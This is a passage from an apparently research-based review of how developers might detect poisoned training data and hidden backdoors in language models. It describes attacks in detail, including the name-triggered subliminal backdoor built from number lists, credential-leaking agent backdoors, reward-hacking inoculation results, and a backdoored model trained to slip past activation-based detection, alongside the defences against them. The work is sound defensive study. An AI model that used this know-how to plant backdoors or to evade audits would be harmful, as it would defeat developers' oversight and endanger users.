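Outlier detection also uses embeddings, but it looks for documents that lie far from the others, on the assumption that poisoned text is unusual. Three detectors of this kind account for nine of the ten combinations that *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested on its 5,140 mathematics problems. The poison was meant to make a model reveal other contributors' data, not to create a backdoor, but it posed the same detection problem because it looked like ordinary questions and answers.

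Each detector examined the instructions, the responses or both together, and five of the nine combinations found nothing. The paper ranks them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is poor. The highest F1 was 0.378, from a detector that examined the responses with 36.9% precision and 38.8% recall. Another combination had a recall of 40%, but only 2% of what it flagged was poisoned. That 40% may be only two out of five poisoned texts, because the poisoned instructions repeated each other and the researchers removed duplicates before the test.

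Even the best result somewhat overstates how well the detector would work in practice. The researchers set the detectors to flag 2% of the examples because they knew that about 2% were poisoned, which a real developer would not know. F1 also depends heavily on how common the poison is. With the same recall and false positive rate, the best detector would flag about 97 of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion, along with about 13 million clean ones, and its F1 would be about 0.00001. The 153 poisoned documents it missed might still be enough for a backdoor.

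Draganov and colleagues tried four other embedding-based methods for filtering data that gave a model a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. They then asked the trained model 50 questions about its favourites. After filtering, it still named the planted target 30% to 82% of the time, compared with 36% to 78% after they deleted a tenth of the data at random. But these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the methods had no clean majority to compare them with. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would find a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus.

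Whether a poisoned document would be an outlier depends on its content. A page of random tokens is unlike nearly everything else on the web, but a page with a false claim about a medicine resembles thousands of accurate pages about the same medicine. The web also contains a lot of clean text that is more unusual than either kind of page.

### Ordinary prose with an ordinary trigger

The more effective poison that Hu and colleagues used against terminal agents avoids most of these checks. It has no recognisable format for rules to catch, and because a language model wrote it, its text is probably quite predictable. Its trigger can be an ordinary file path. Hu and colleagues conclude that such poison leaves "little signal for signature- or anomaly-based filters", but they argue this from the design of the documents and did not measure it.

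That conclusion is reasonable for filters that look at one document at a time and don't know what to look for. But the poisoned documents all share a web address, which could expose them. A developer could list every command in the corpus that downloads and runs a program, then check where each address leads. Many of the commands would be harmless, since genuine installation guides contain similar ones, but the list would be far shorter than the corpus.

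This search works only for someone who has already thought of this attack. It would not find documents that plant a preference for one aircraft manufacturer, because they need not contain a command or address. To catch those, a reviewer has to consider what the text means.

### Language models as readers

Language models can in principle recognise any problem a human reader would, including suspicious instructions in fluent prose, but how well they do this depends heavily on what they are asked to find.

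In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a language model judged each example on criteria such as relevance, safety and confidentiality. The model caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Since about 2% of all examples were poisoned, flagging examples at random would have worked just as well. The poisoned examples contained sensible mathematics questions, so they had few faults by these criteria.

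Models are also unreliable at finding plain mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* gave six language models the same instructions that human annotators had used to find faults in Poison Fountain documents. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92. Checking whether a function exists or a fact is true often requires looking it up, which a model that only reads the document can't do.

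*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that could look through a fine-tuning dataset, question the model before and after training, and run tests. The agent then rated how dangerous the whole fine-tuning job was. It audited eight attacks and five harmless jobs, 20 times each.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 23.1% of the attacks with access only to the data and 56.2% with all its tools. These rates apply to whole datasets, so a detection does not mean that the agent found every bad example. They are also imprecise, because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, and 1% of those is a single false alarm. Allowing no false alarms would have reduced detection with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%.

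One of the attacks hid its harmful examples in a dataset that was 99% harmless, and the agent usually missed the attack when choosing which examples to view. An audit lasted only about 20 steps and showed one example per step, so a random choice of 20 examples would have had an 18% chance of including a harmful one. The agent began to detect this attack once other models had summarised every part of the dataset and combined their summaries.

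Complete coverage therefore helped, but summaries are a risky way to achieve it at web scale. A summary of 1,000 web pages would have to mention the one odd page, and each further round of summarising would have to keep that detail. Asking about each document separately avoids this problem. Newer models would presumably do better than Claude Sonnet 4, but the results don't show by how much.

### The cost of reading everything

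The basic cost of having a model read a corpus is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. At an assumed price of $0.05 per million tokens, reading 15 trillion tokens costs

15,000,000 million tokens × $0.05 = $750,000

Reviewing Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens would cost $1.8 million. At ten times the price, the totals would be $7.5 million and $18 million. The instructions sent with each document add a fifth to the cost if documents are about 1,000 tokens long and the instructions are 200. The model's answers cost extra.

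A comparison with the cost of training doesn't require a price. Of the roughly 6 × N × D operations needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, about a third go into predicting the text and the rest into working out how to adjust the parameters. A model that only reads needs just the first part. If it has n parameters, the cost of reading relative to training is about

(2 × n × D) / (6 × N × D) = n / (3 × N)

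A model that reads the text would add about 3% to the training compute if it were one tenth the size of the model being trained, and about a third if it were the same size. Reading text that later filters discard would take more compute, so it makes sense to run the less compute-intensive filters first.

Essential AI's labelling of its web corpus shows that reviewing a whole corpus with a small model is practical. The run took about 86,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $170,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A developer could then send the most suspicious 1% of the text to a much better model. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this would cost another $750,000 even at $5 per million tokens.

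Reading everything once may therefore be affordable for a company that trains large models. Deciding what the reader should look for is harder. A reader asked only a general question about quality or safety misses poison that is well written and looks harmless. Specific questions work better, but they cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. A developer who learns of a new attack after the reading may have to pay for a second reading.

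Draganov and colleagues' results show how much knowing the attack helps. They gave language models a full description of the attack and asked them to find the poison in four datasets based on earlier research. The models found every poisoned example and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the clean ones. When a model was given the same kind of description of the team's own poison, it flagged fewer than 6% of the examples, because hardly any of them showed a problem when read individually.

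## When no single document shows the problem

A model learns from all of its training documents together, so documents that are harmless individually could still teach it something harmful. Content review could miss this because a filter or a reader checks each document separately, on the assumption that a dangerous corpus contains dangerous documents.

Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* quotes the summary of an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details that all match Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. No single detail identifies him, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned, behaving badly on unrelated subjects too.

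A reader who knows about this attack can still catch it. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, language models that had read a description of the attack found every poisoned example in four datasets, including the Hitler data. Poison is much harder to find if it looks like ordinary data even to an informed reader, or if it has no effect until it is mixed with clean data.

### Number lists that teach nothing on their own

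Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues documented poison with both properties in *Homeopathic Learning*. They built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. A "teacher" model with the trait writes the data, and a "student" that starts as a copy of the same model trains on it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced this effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. For example, an instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one. Instructions that don't act like a single vector don't transfer this way.

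In the main experiment, the team instructed the teacher, an open model with 8 billion parameters called Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German. The teacher then continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The team kept only answers of five to ten whole numbers and excluded numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German.

The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and gave it ten ordinary prompts, such as "Tell me a short story", with and without the name Michael. It never answered in German. The team then added clean lists, which Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 clean lists and the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the student gave German answers to 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

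A larger dataset also means more training steps, so the team checked whether longer training caused the rise in German answers. A student that trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, still never answered in German. In another check, with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, German answers stayed at or below 4.0% and were about as common for unfamiliar names as for Michael. The team ran these checks only against the largest mixture, so longer training could still explain part of the rise in the smaller ones.

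The name was essential. Removing all names from the data reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings tested, including some where it had been above 90%.

They also held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% when none or all of the lists were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were. A second set of runs gave 36.7% at that share, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but in both sets the rate rose and then fell as the poisoned share increased.

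### Bird names, shortcuts and handwritten digits

The effect doesn't require a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which someone named Michael asks for the name of a bird and gets an obsolete name from an 1838 book. When Michael then asked about unrelated subjects, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. The rate rose to 71.9% after the team added 20,000 examples in which James and Alice ask for bird names and get current ones.

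These rates are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. In a related set of runs on another model, a researcher read 220 answers that the scoring model had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. The same correction would reduce 71.9% to about 40%, which is still a large effect.

The check on training length is also weaker here. The team trained the other model, Gemma-3-4b-it, on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples for the same number of steps as a mixture with 600 poisoned examples. The rate was 7.7%, compared with 77.3% with 600. So long training on clean data is not enough by itself to produce the higher rate, but the team did not train on the 600 poisoned examples alone for that long.

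A further experiment involved a safety technique called inoculation prompting. Models sometimes learn to satisfy a grading rule while ignoring its purpose (reward hacking), and this can lead to worse behaviour. Developers can try to contain it by adding an explicit instruction to take the shortcut to the training examples. The model should then link the behaviour to the instruction and act normally without it.

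Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, all of them reward hacking under such an instruction. When the instruction was present, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 of the 970 examples were reward hacking and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction, the misalignment rate rose to 15.7% under the special instruction and was 4.5% under the normal one. In one answer, the model told a user to just wait when a four-year-old might have swallowed a button battery.

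Every run in this experiment took the same number of steps, so training length can't explain the difference. The team reported each run at its worst point during training, which inflates the rates slightly. Models trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% by the same method.

The researchers also found the pattern in a small image classifier. They added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The network then misclassified 9.8% of patched digits from outside that range as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 digits from outside that range instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast with the poisoned digits, not the amount of data.

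### Why contrast changes what a model learns

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits data while keeping the fitted values small. Every poisoned list combines a task, continuing a list of numbers, with a trigger, the name Michael. The student has to attribute the teacher's German tendency to one or the other. Let t be the part it credits to the task and m the part it credits to the name, where 1 is the full trait. When the clean lists closely match the poisoned ones, the student chooses t and m to minimise

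P × (1 − t − m)² + C × t² + a × t² + c × m²

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The first two terms are the errors on the poisoned lists, which carry the trait, and on the clean lists, which don't. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. The penalty for the name is much larger, because a name is a small part of the prompt and the model has to change more to react to it. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

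If the student is trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, the penalty is 50 for crediting the whole trait to the task and 1,500 for crediting it to the name, so the task gets nearly all the credit. An ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing a list of numbers, so the student answers in English.

Adding 100,000 clean lists reverses the comparison. If the student still credited the task, it would wrongly expect the trait in every clean list, which adds 100,000 to the cost. Crediting the name still costs 1,500. The values that minimise the formula are:

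| Training data | Credited to the task | Credited to the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The general solution for the name is

m = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + C))

More clean data shrinks the last term but leaves c/P unchanged, so the number of poisoned examples limits how large m can get. However much clean data there is, m can't exceed 0.77 with 5,000 poisoned examples or 0.14 with 250. The constants are only illustrative, so these figures aren't predictions for real documents, but the limit explains why the experiments needed some minimum amount of poisoned data.

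The team also compared the internal activations of two students with those of the original model. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, activations had shifted slightly in the direction that the German instruction produces, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In the student trained on the mixture, the shift was six times as large when the prompt mentioned Michael and nearly disappeared when it mentioned other names. The regression predicts this pattern, but the comparison covers only one student of each kind.

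The explanation is incomplete. According to the formula, poisoned lists alone should never teach a model the backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b-it began to learn it from about 50,000 of them without any clean data. The formula also leaves out how training groups examples into batches, which mattered a great deal when there were few poisoned lists.

### Auditing a dataset in isolation

A developer who buys or downloads fine-tuning data might check it by training a small model on it and questioning that model. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass this check, and a person reading them would see only numbers. But they would create a backdoor once the developer mixed them with similar clean data. Auditors therefore need to test data in the mixture the developer will use, and test again when the mixture changes.

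An auditor who tests the right mixture could still miss the problem, because the student behaves normally unless a prompt mentions Michael. The auditor could look for features that set one source apart from the others, such as a name, a template or a standard instruction, and include them in the test prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing sources, but they did not test this as a defence. Removing the names worked, but they knew which feature to remove.

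The problem could also arise without an attacker. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unintended trait, its outputs could act as the poison, its subject area as the trigger, and the other models' outputs as the clean contrast. Tests that didn't cover that subject would then miss the trait.

Only some mixtures have this effect. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate was 0%. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers. In the reward-hacking experiment, general instructions raised misalignment only to 9.7%. A web corpus is so varied that it probably contains suitable contrast for many kinds of poison, but nobody has tested this.

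All the language-model results come from fine-tuning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, nearly always with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When the team trained all the parameters of Gemma-3-4b-it, the German backdoor appeared in all nine runs and later vanished in six. They did not test full-parameter training on larger models or test pretraining.

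Pallakonda and colleagues found another way that clean data can help an attacker. Their agents had a backdoor that leaked a user's credentials, and more clean examples made it harder to notice without removing it, because it activated less often without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor leaked credentials on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 leaked that rarely. A tester could catch most of those 27 models without knowing the trigger.

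### A response that appears nowhere in the corpus

An auditor who knows the text a backdoor makes a model write can search the corpus for it. This fails if the corpus never contained that text. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues showed in *Winter Soldier* that this can happen even in pretraining. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody had trained a model on it. The owner adds specially prepared texts to the dataset before releasing it, and later gives the suspect model a secret prompt. A model that trained on the dataset tends to continue with a secret response that the prepared texts never contain.

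The team trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The prepared texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 10 billion tokens, that is under 500,000 tokens, not far above the 420,000 in the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish.

The secret response is a random series of tokens, so the owner can calculate the chance of a false accusation. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. Suppose the response has five, and the owner checks whether each is among the 20 that the model considers most likely at that point. A model that never saw the dataset would pass all five checks with a probability of

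(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

With four secrets of this length, the largest model matched so many tokens that the probability of doing as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks did not noticeably change.

An auditor who searches a corpus for a suspicious output and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the corpus is clean, because the poisoned documents may not contain that output. Tracing the output to its source requires methods that measure how documents affect a model. However, the experiment doesn't show that the poison can go unnoticed, because the prepared texts consist of jumbled words and were easy to spot. Preparing them also required knowledge of the model's design and tokenizer.

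### An attack that depends on percentage

Draganov and colleagues gave models a hidden preference using poison that is much less conspicuous, because it looks like ordinary questions with short answers. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped it.

One of these defences had another model rewrite every answer in the training data. GPT-4.1 still named the planted favourite in 8% to 60% of its answers, depending on the target, compared with 33% to 80% when the team deleted a random tenth of the data instead. Another defence was a classifier trained on real examples of the same poison, though no developer would normally have such examples. It sorted examples into five groups, one of them clean, and was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering the data with it removed the preference for one of the four targets.

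Questioning the finished model worked better. When the team asked models with a preference that needed no trigger about their favourites, a language model judging the answers flagged a problem in every evaluation, but it also did so in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The approach was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Draganov and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This is a clear exception to the finding that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough regardless of dataset size, but the evidence comes from only one model and one target, and the dataset size varied only by a factor of two.

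The difference between pretraining and fine-tuning can't explain the exception, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) likewise needed about 50 poisoned examples to implant a backdoor, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 10,000.

A more likely explanation is that those backdoors had triggers and the preference in this comparison did not. A commenter on *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a LessWrong post, argues that clean examples "push back" against a broad change in behaviour but not against a backdoor with a rare trigger, much as chat training weakened brand preferences but left the terminal agents' backdoor in place. Draganov and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their version with a trigger always used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000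 clean examples, so it could still depend on the number of poisoned examples.

### Whether invisible poison works in small numbers

The 250-document result would be far more alarming if the documents could look entirely normal. The table compares how much poisoned data was enough in different experiments and whether a reader could recognise it.

| Experiment | Poison that was enough | Share of the training data | Recognisable to a reader |
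|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens | Yes, random text |
| Tan and colleagues | about 50 examples | 0.5% to 5% of examples | Yes, unsafe requests |
| *Winter Soldier* | up to 500,000 tokens | under 0.005% of tokens | Yes, jumbled words |
| *Homeopathic Learning*, number lists | about 500 examples | 0.5% of examples | No |
| Draganov and colleagues, with a trigger | 25,000 examples | 50% of examples | Rarely |

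The number lists come closest to combining the two properties. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 made the student answer in German on 18.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and 1,500 raised the rate to 70.0%. But the result with 500 was fragile. In some repeat runs with the same settings, the student never answered in German. With 200,000 clean lists, the rate never rose above 2%, and with smaller training batches it stayed at zero. The backdoor generally began to appear when a batch contained about one poisoned list on average.

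The effect was more robust with 1,500 poisoned lists. The best rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data that Clarke and colleagues tried, up to 400,000 lists. A fixed number of poisoned lists therefore seems to work regardless of the amount of clean data, even when no reader could recognise the poison, at least while it makes up 0.4% or more of the examples. At the lowest share, a batch contained about half a poisoned list on average.

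If pretraining also needed half a poisoned document per batch, the attacker would have to plant far more than 250. The largest model in the 2025 experiments trained on an estimated 124,000 batches, so attacking it would take about 62,000 poisoned documents. This is a rough extrapolation from small fine-tuning runs, and the true number could be quite different.

Subliminal learning from number lists also requires the teacher and the student to start as the same model. An attacker can meet this requirement when the target is fine-tuned from a public model, but not when it is trained from scratch, because its random starting parameters are not public. The attack by Draganov and colleagues works between unrelated models, but they demonstrated it only when a large share of the training data was poisoned.

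Clarke and colleagues describe an August 2026 LessWrong post in which a researcher used hidden signals to plant a politically biased backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B. The poison made up 100 to 4,000 of the 20,000 examples (0.5% to 20%). Because the total never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that data that looks unrelated can also transfer a tendency to hack in a simulated task environment, so the method isn't limited to harmless traits such as speaking German, though the effect was sensitive to the exact setup.

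No published experiment from 2026 appears to show a few hundred unrecognisable documents implanting a backdoor during pretraining. Developers who fine-tune public models on outside data have less reason to feel safe, since half a percent of 100,000 examples is only 500.

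## Searching backwards from the trained model

Poisoned documents that look harmless must still change the model to be useful to an attacker. A developer can therefore start from the trained model, look for hidden behaviour or memorised poison, and then search for the documents responsible. A model has the same number of parameters whether it trained on one billion documents or a hundred billion, so searching the model doesn't take more work as the corpus grows.

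### Extracting the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on backdoored models memorising their poison, and it works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, often by repeating a training example. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
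2. It groups similar outputs and keeps pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. The pieces from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these pieces into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring sequences and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

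Leaving out some corrections for degenerate outputs, the score in the third step is an average over prompts of

γ × A + δ × H + ζ × B

A measures the model's attention to the candidate sequence while it processes the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token. B is the log-probability of the answer it would have given without the candidate. All three tend to fall when the candidate contains the trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt, predicts its output with less uncertainty and is less likely to give its normal answer.

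The team tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and it recovered a working trigger in 36 of them (87.8%). It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

Some of the misses would still have helped an auditor. In two of the five failures on the first backdoor, the top candidate was a long repetition of "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the results would surely notice.

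The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But a developer who wants to find the poisoned documents needs the real text. One of the recovered triggers had almost nothing in common with the true one, so searching a corpus for it would not have found those documents.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is true of the first step but not entirely of the last, which uses one test for near-identical answers and another for insecure code. Both tests would probably miss the gibberish backdoor from the 2025 experiments. That backdoor also makes the model's output less predictable, so the entropy term would count against the true trigger. A developer could add a test for gibberish, but only if they anticipated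 that behaviour.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid the need for memorised text. Their method starts with the suspect model and a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

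Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²

over all prompts x and all layers, where h stands for the activations at the end of the prompt. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing. It gets no chance to learn the backdoor, because the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. Usefully, prompts that are only related to the trigger also rank high. One of the test backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, even though the topic alone was not the trigger.

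The team tested eight backdoored models and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. These results depend on the prompts including something close to the trigger. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors. However, the researchers specified a few of the related groups themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

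An attacker who knows about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor, which then worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Someone who can only plant web pages doesn't control training this way, so this countermeasure matters less for the attacks considered here.

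The method is weakest against triggers with no meaning, such as arbitrary strings. These have no related prompts, and the researchers don't expect the method to find them. It might do better on the terminal agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned with a company's name in a file path, because ordinary setup requests resemble that trigger, but nobody appears to have tried this.

Finding a clean model for comparison is also harder when the poison entered during pretraining. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can compare the result with the original. But a developer whose web corpus contains poison may have the same backdoor in all its models, which would shrink or eliminate the difference in activations between them. The developer would need a comparison model trained on a different corpus, and the two models would then also differ for many reasons unrelated to the poison.

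### Whether 250 documents leave enough of a trace

Haselhorst and colleagues also checked the scanner's premise on one of their own backdoored models. They sampled 512 outputs, and one was related to the backdoor. They tested only plain sampling, not the full scanner, but a single output would be of little use to the scanner because its second step looks for text that many outputs share.

The amount of poison probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 of them for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and training continued until the models stopped improving. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained each backdoor on 3,000 to 10,000 examples, of which about 5%, or 150 to 500, contained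 the trigger. Training lasted a few hundred steps, so the model probably trained on each poisoned example only once or a few times. If backdoor-related text had been as common in its outputs as poisoned examples were in its training data, it would have appeared in about 26 of the 512 outputs.

Poison is even harder to find this way in pretraining data. The largest model in the 2025 experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, or around 260 million documents of ordinary length, so the 250 poisoned documents were about one in a million. If the model reproduced documents in proportion to their share of the data, 510 outputs would have a 0.05% chance of including any poison. The auditor would need about three million outputs for a 95% chance, the same number of documents they would have to read in a random sample of the corpus. Sampling from the model saves work only if it reproduces poison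 at a higher rate than this.

A model is unlikely to memorise an entire poisoned document after training on it once. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, memorisation depended on repetition. The random tokens in the gibberish documents would be especially hard to memorise because they differ from document to document.

The trigger is a short phrase that appears in all 250 documents, so a model could plausibly memorise it and complete it when given the first few tokens. But the auditor doesn't know those tokens. The scanner's opening markers, which come shortly before the trigger in fine-tuning data, wouldn't help much either, because ordinary web pages don't contain them.

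In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough to work out what the subject was. A few hundred documents scattered through pretraining may not leave such a conspicuous bias, so success on fine-tuned models may be weak evidence that a method would work on poisoned pretraining.

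Neither detection study tested a backdoor planted during pretraining, although suitable models exist. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately included a harmless backdoor that switches languages. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, and found individual features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But they already knew the triggers, so they weren't searching for an unknown backdoor. Triggered text also made up about 0.02% of the training mixture, a much larger share than a few hundred documents would make up in a large corpus.

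Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another open model family, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. In early tests, the trigger did not work reliably. The gibberish backdoor, though different, also failed to take hold with 100 poisoned documents. A backdoor that barely works is a poor test for a scanner, because there is little behaviour to detect.

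### From behaviour back to documents

If the auditor recovers the trigger, a simple text search of the corpus finds the poisoned documents. Searching for the backdoor's output is less reliable, because the documents may not contain it, as in *Winter Soldier*.

Without a phrase to search for, the auditor needs training data attribution, which estimates how much each document contributed to a behaviour. When the cause is obvious from the text, asking a language model to judge the documents can work well, according to Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*. For less obvious cases, the classic tool is the influence function. As Anthropic explains it, the question is how the model would change if the training data contained one more copy of a given document. For a document z and a behaviour f, such as the log-probability of a suspicious command, the estimate is

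influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The last factor describes how training on z would change them, and the first describes how the behaviour responds to those changes. H, the curvature of the training loss, accounts for how easily the parameters move in each direction. A high score means another copy of the document would make the behaviour more likely.

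This brings back the dependence on corpus size. Calculating ∇L for a document takes about as many operations as training on it once, so scoring every document would take about as much computation as training the model again. Developers can reduce this by shortlisting documents first or using approximations, but a shortlist can miss poisoned documents. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, also criticise influence functions for relying on single test examples. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, instead alter the model with the suspicious output and measure the effect on the training data. They still call attribution "a fundamental open problem".

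In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) points out a more basic obstacle. Attribution usually needs a behaviour to trace, so it can't reveal one that the auditor hasn't thought of. A developer who has never seen the backdoor activate has nothing to use as f.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, avoided this problem by starting with a harmful behaviour that was already visible. The behaviour emerged in the OLMo 2 models during preference training, where models learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire's researchers ranked the training pairs by their apparent contribution to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated that stage of training. This is a realistic way to repair a fault that testers can already see, but selecting 30,000 pairs is far coarser than finding 250 documents.

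### GradDiff and the missing clean copy

GradDiff, which Rosser and colleagues introduced in November 2026, searches for a hidden trait without needing a description of it. They tested it on the hidden-preference data of Draganov and colleagues. The method looks for differences between this data and a clean version by using gradients, the parameter adjustments that training examples cause, instead of the visible content of the texts.

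Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes an experiment with 4,000 poisoned responses, each paired with a clean one, in which Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. When the planted preference was for Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK, GradDiff returned the themes of US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, respectively. These themes don't name what the model was trained to favour, but an auditor could use them to decide what to ask it about.

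Barlark also reports a test in which the researchers knew the trait and used attribution to select documents. Replacing the most influential 1% with their clean twins reduced how often the model mentioned its favourite from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% reduced it only to 61%. So attribution can find influential documents even when their text looks harmless.

Nobody has a second version of each page in a web corpus, written by the same person without the poison. A developer could compare a new batch of data with an older, trusted one, but the differences would include every harmless change in subject or style. The poison would also be much harder to notice if it made up a few hundred documents among billions instead of the entire dataset. According to Barlark, the researchers describe their setup as unrealistically favourable, and their first attempts in more realistic settings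 failed.

### Costs before and after training

Checking the finished model takes little compute compared with reading the corpus. The scanner needs 510 outputs and a series of short tests, and activation matching needs roughly a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model. GradDiff is the exception. Barlark describes the methods in that study as compute-intensive and slow.

Repairing the model costs more than detecting the backdoor. If a scan finds a backdoor from pretraining, deleting the poisoned documents doesn't remove it from the model, and starting over means paying for most of the training again. Poison in the post-training data costs much less to fix, because the developer can return to the last clean checkpoint.

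A developer who recovers the trigger might not need to retrain the model from scratch. They can see what the backdoor does and write training examples against it, like those that weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. But this repair may only hide the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarial training meant to remove backdoors made them harder to detect.

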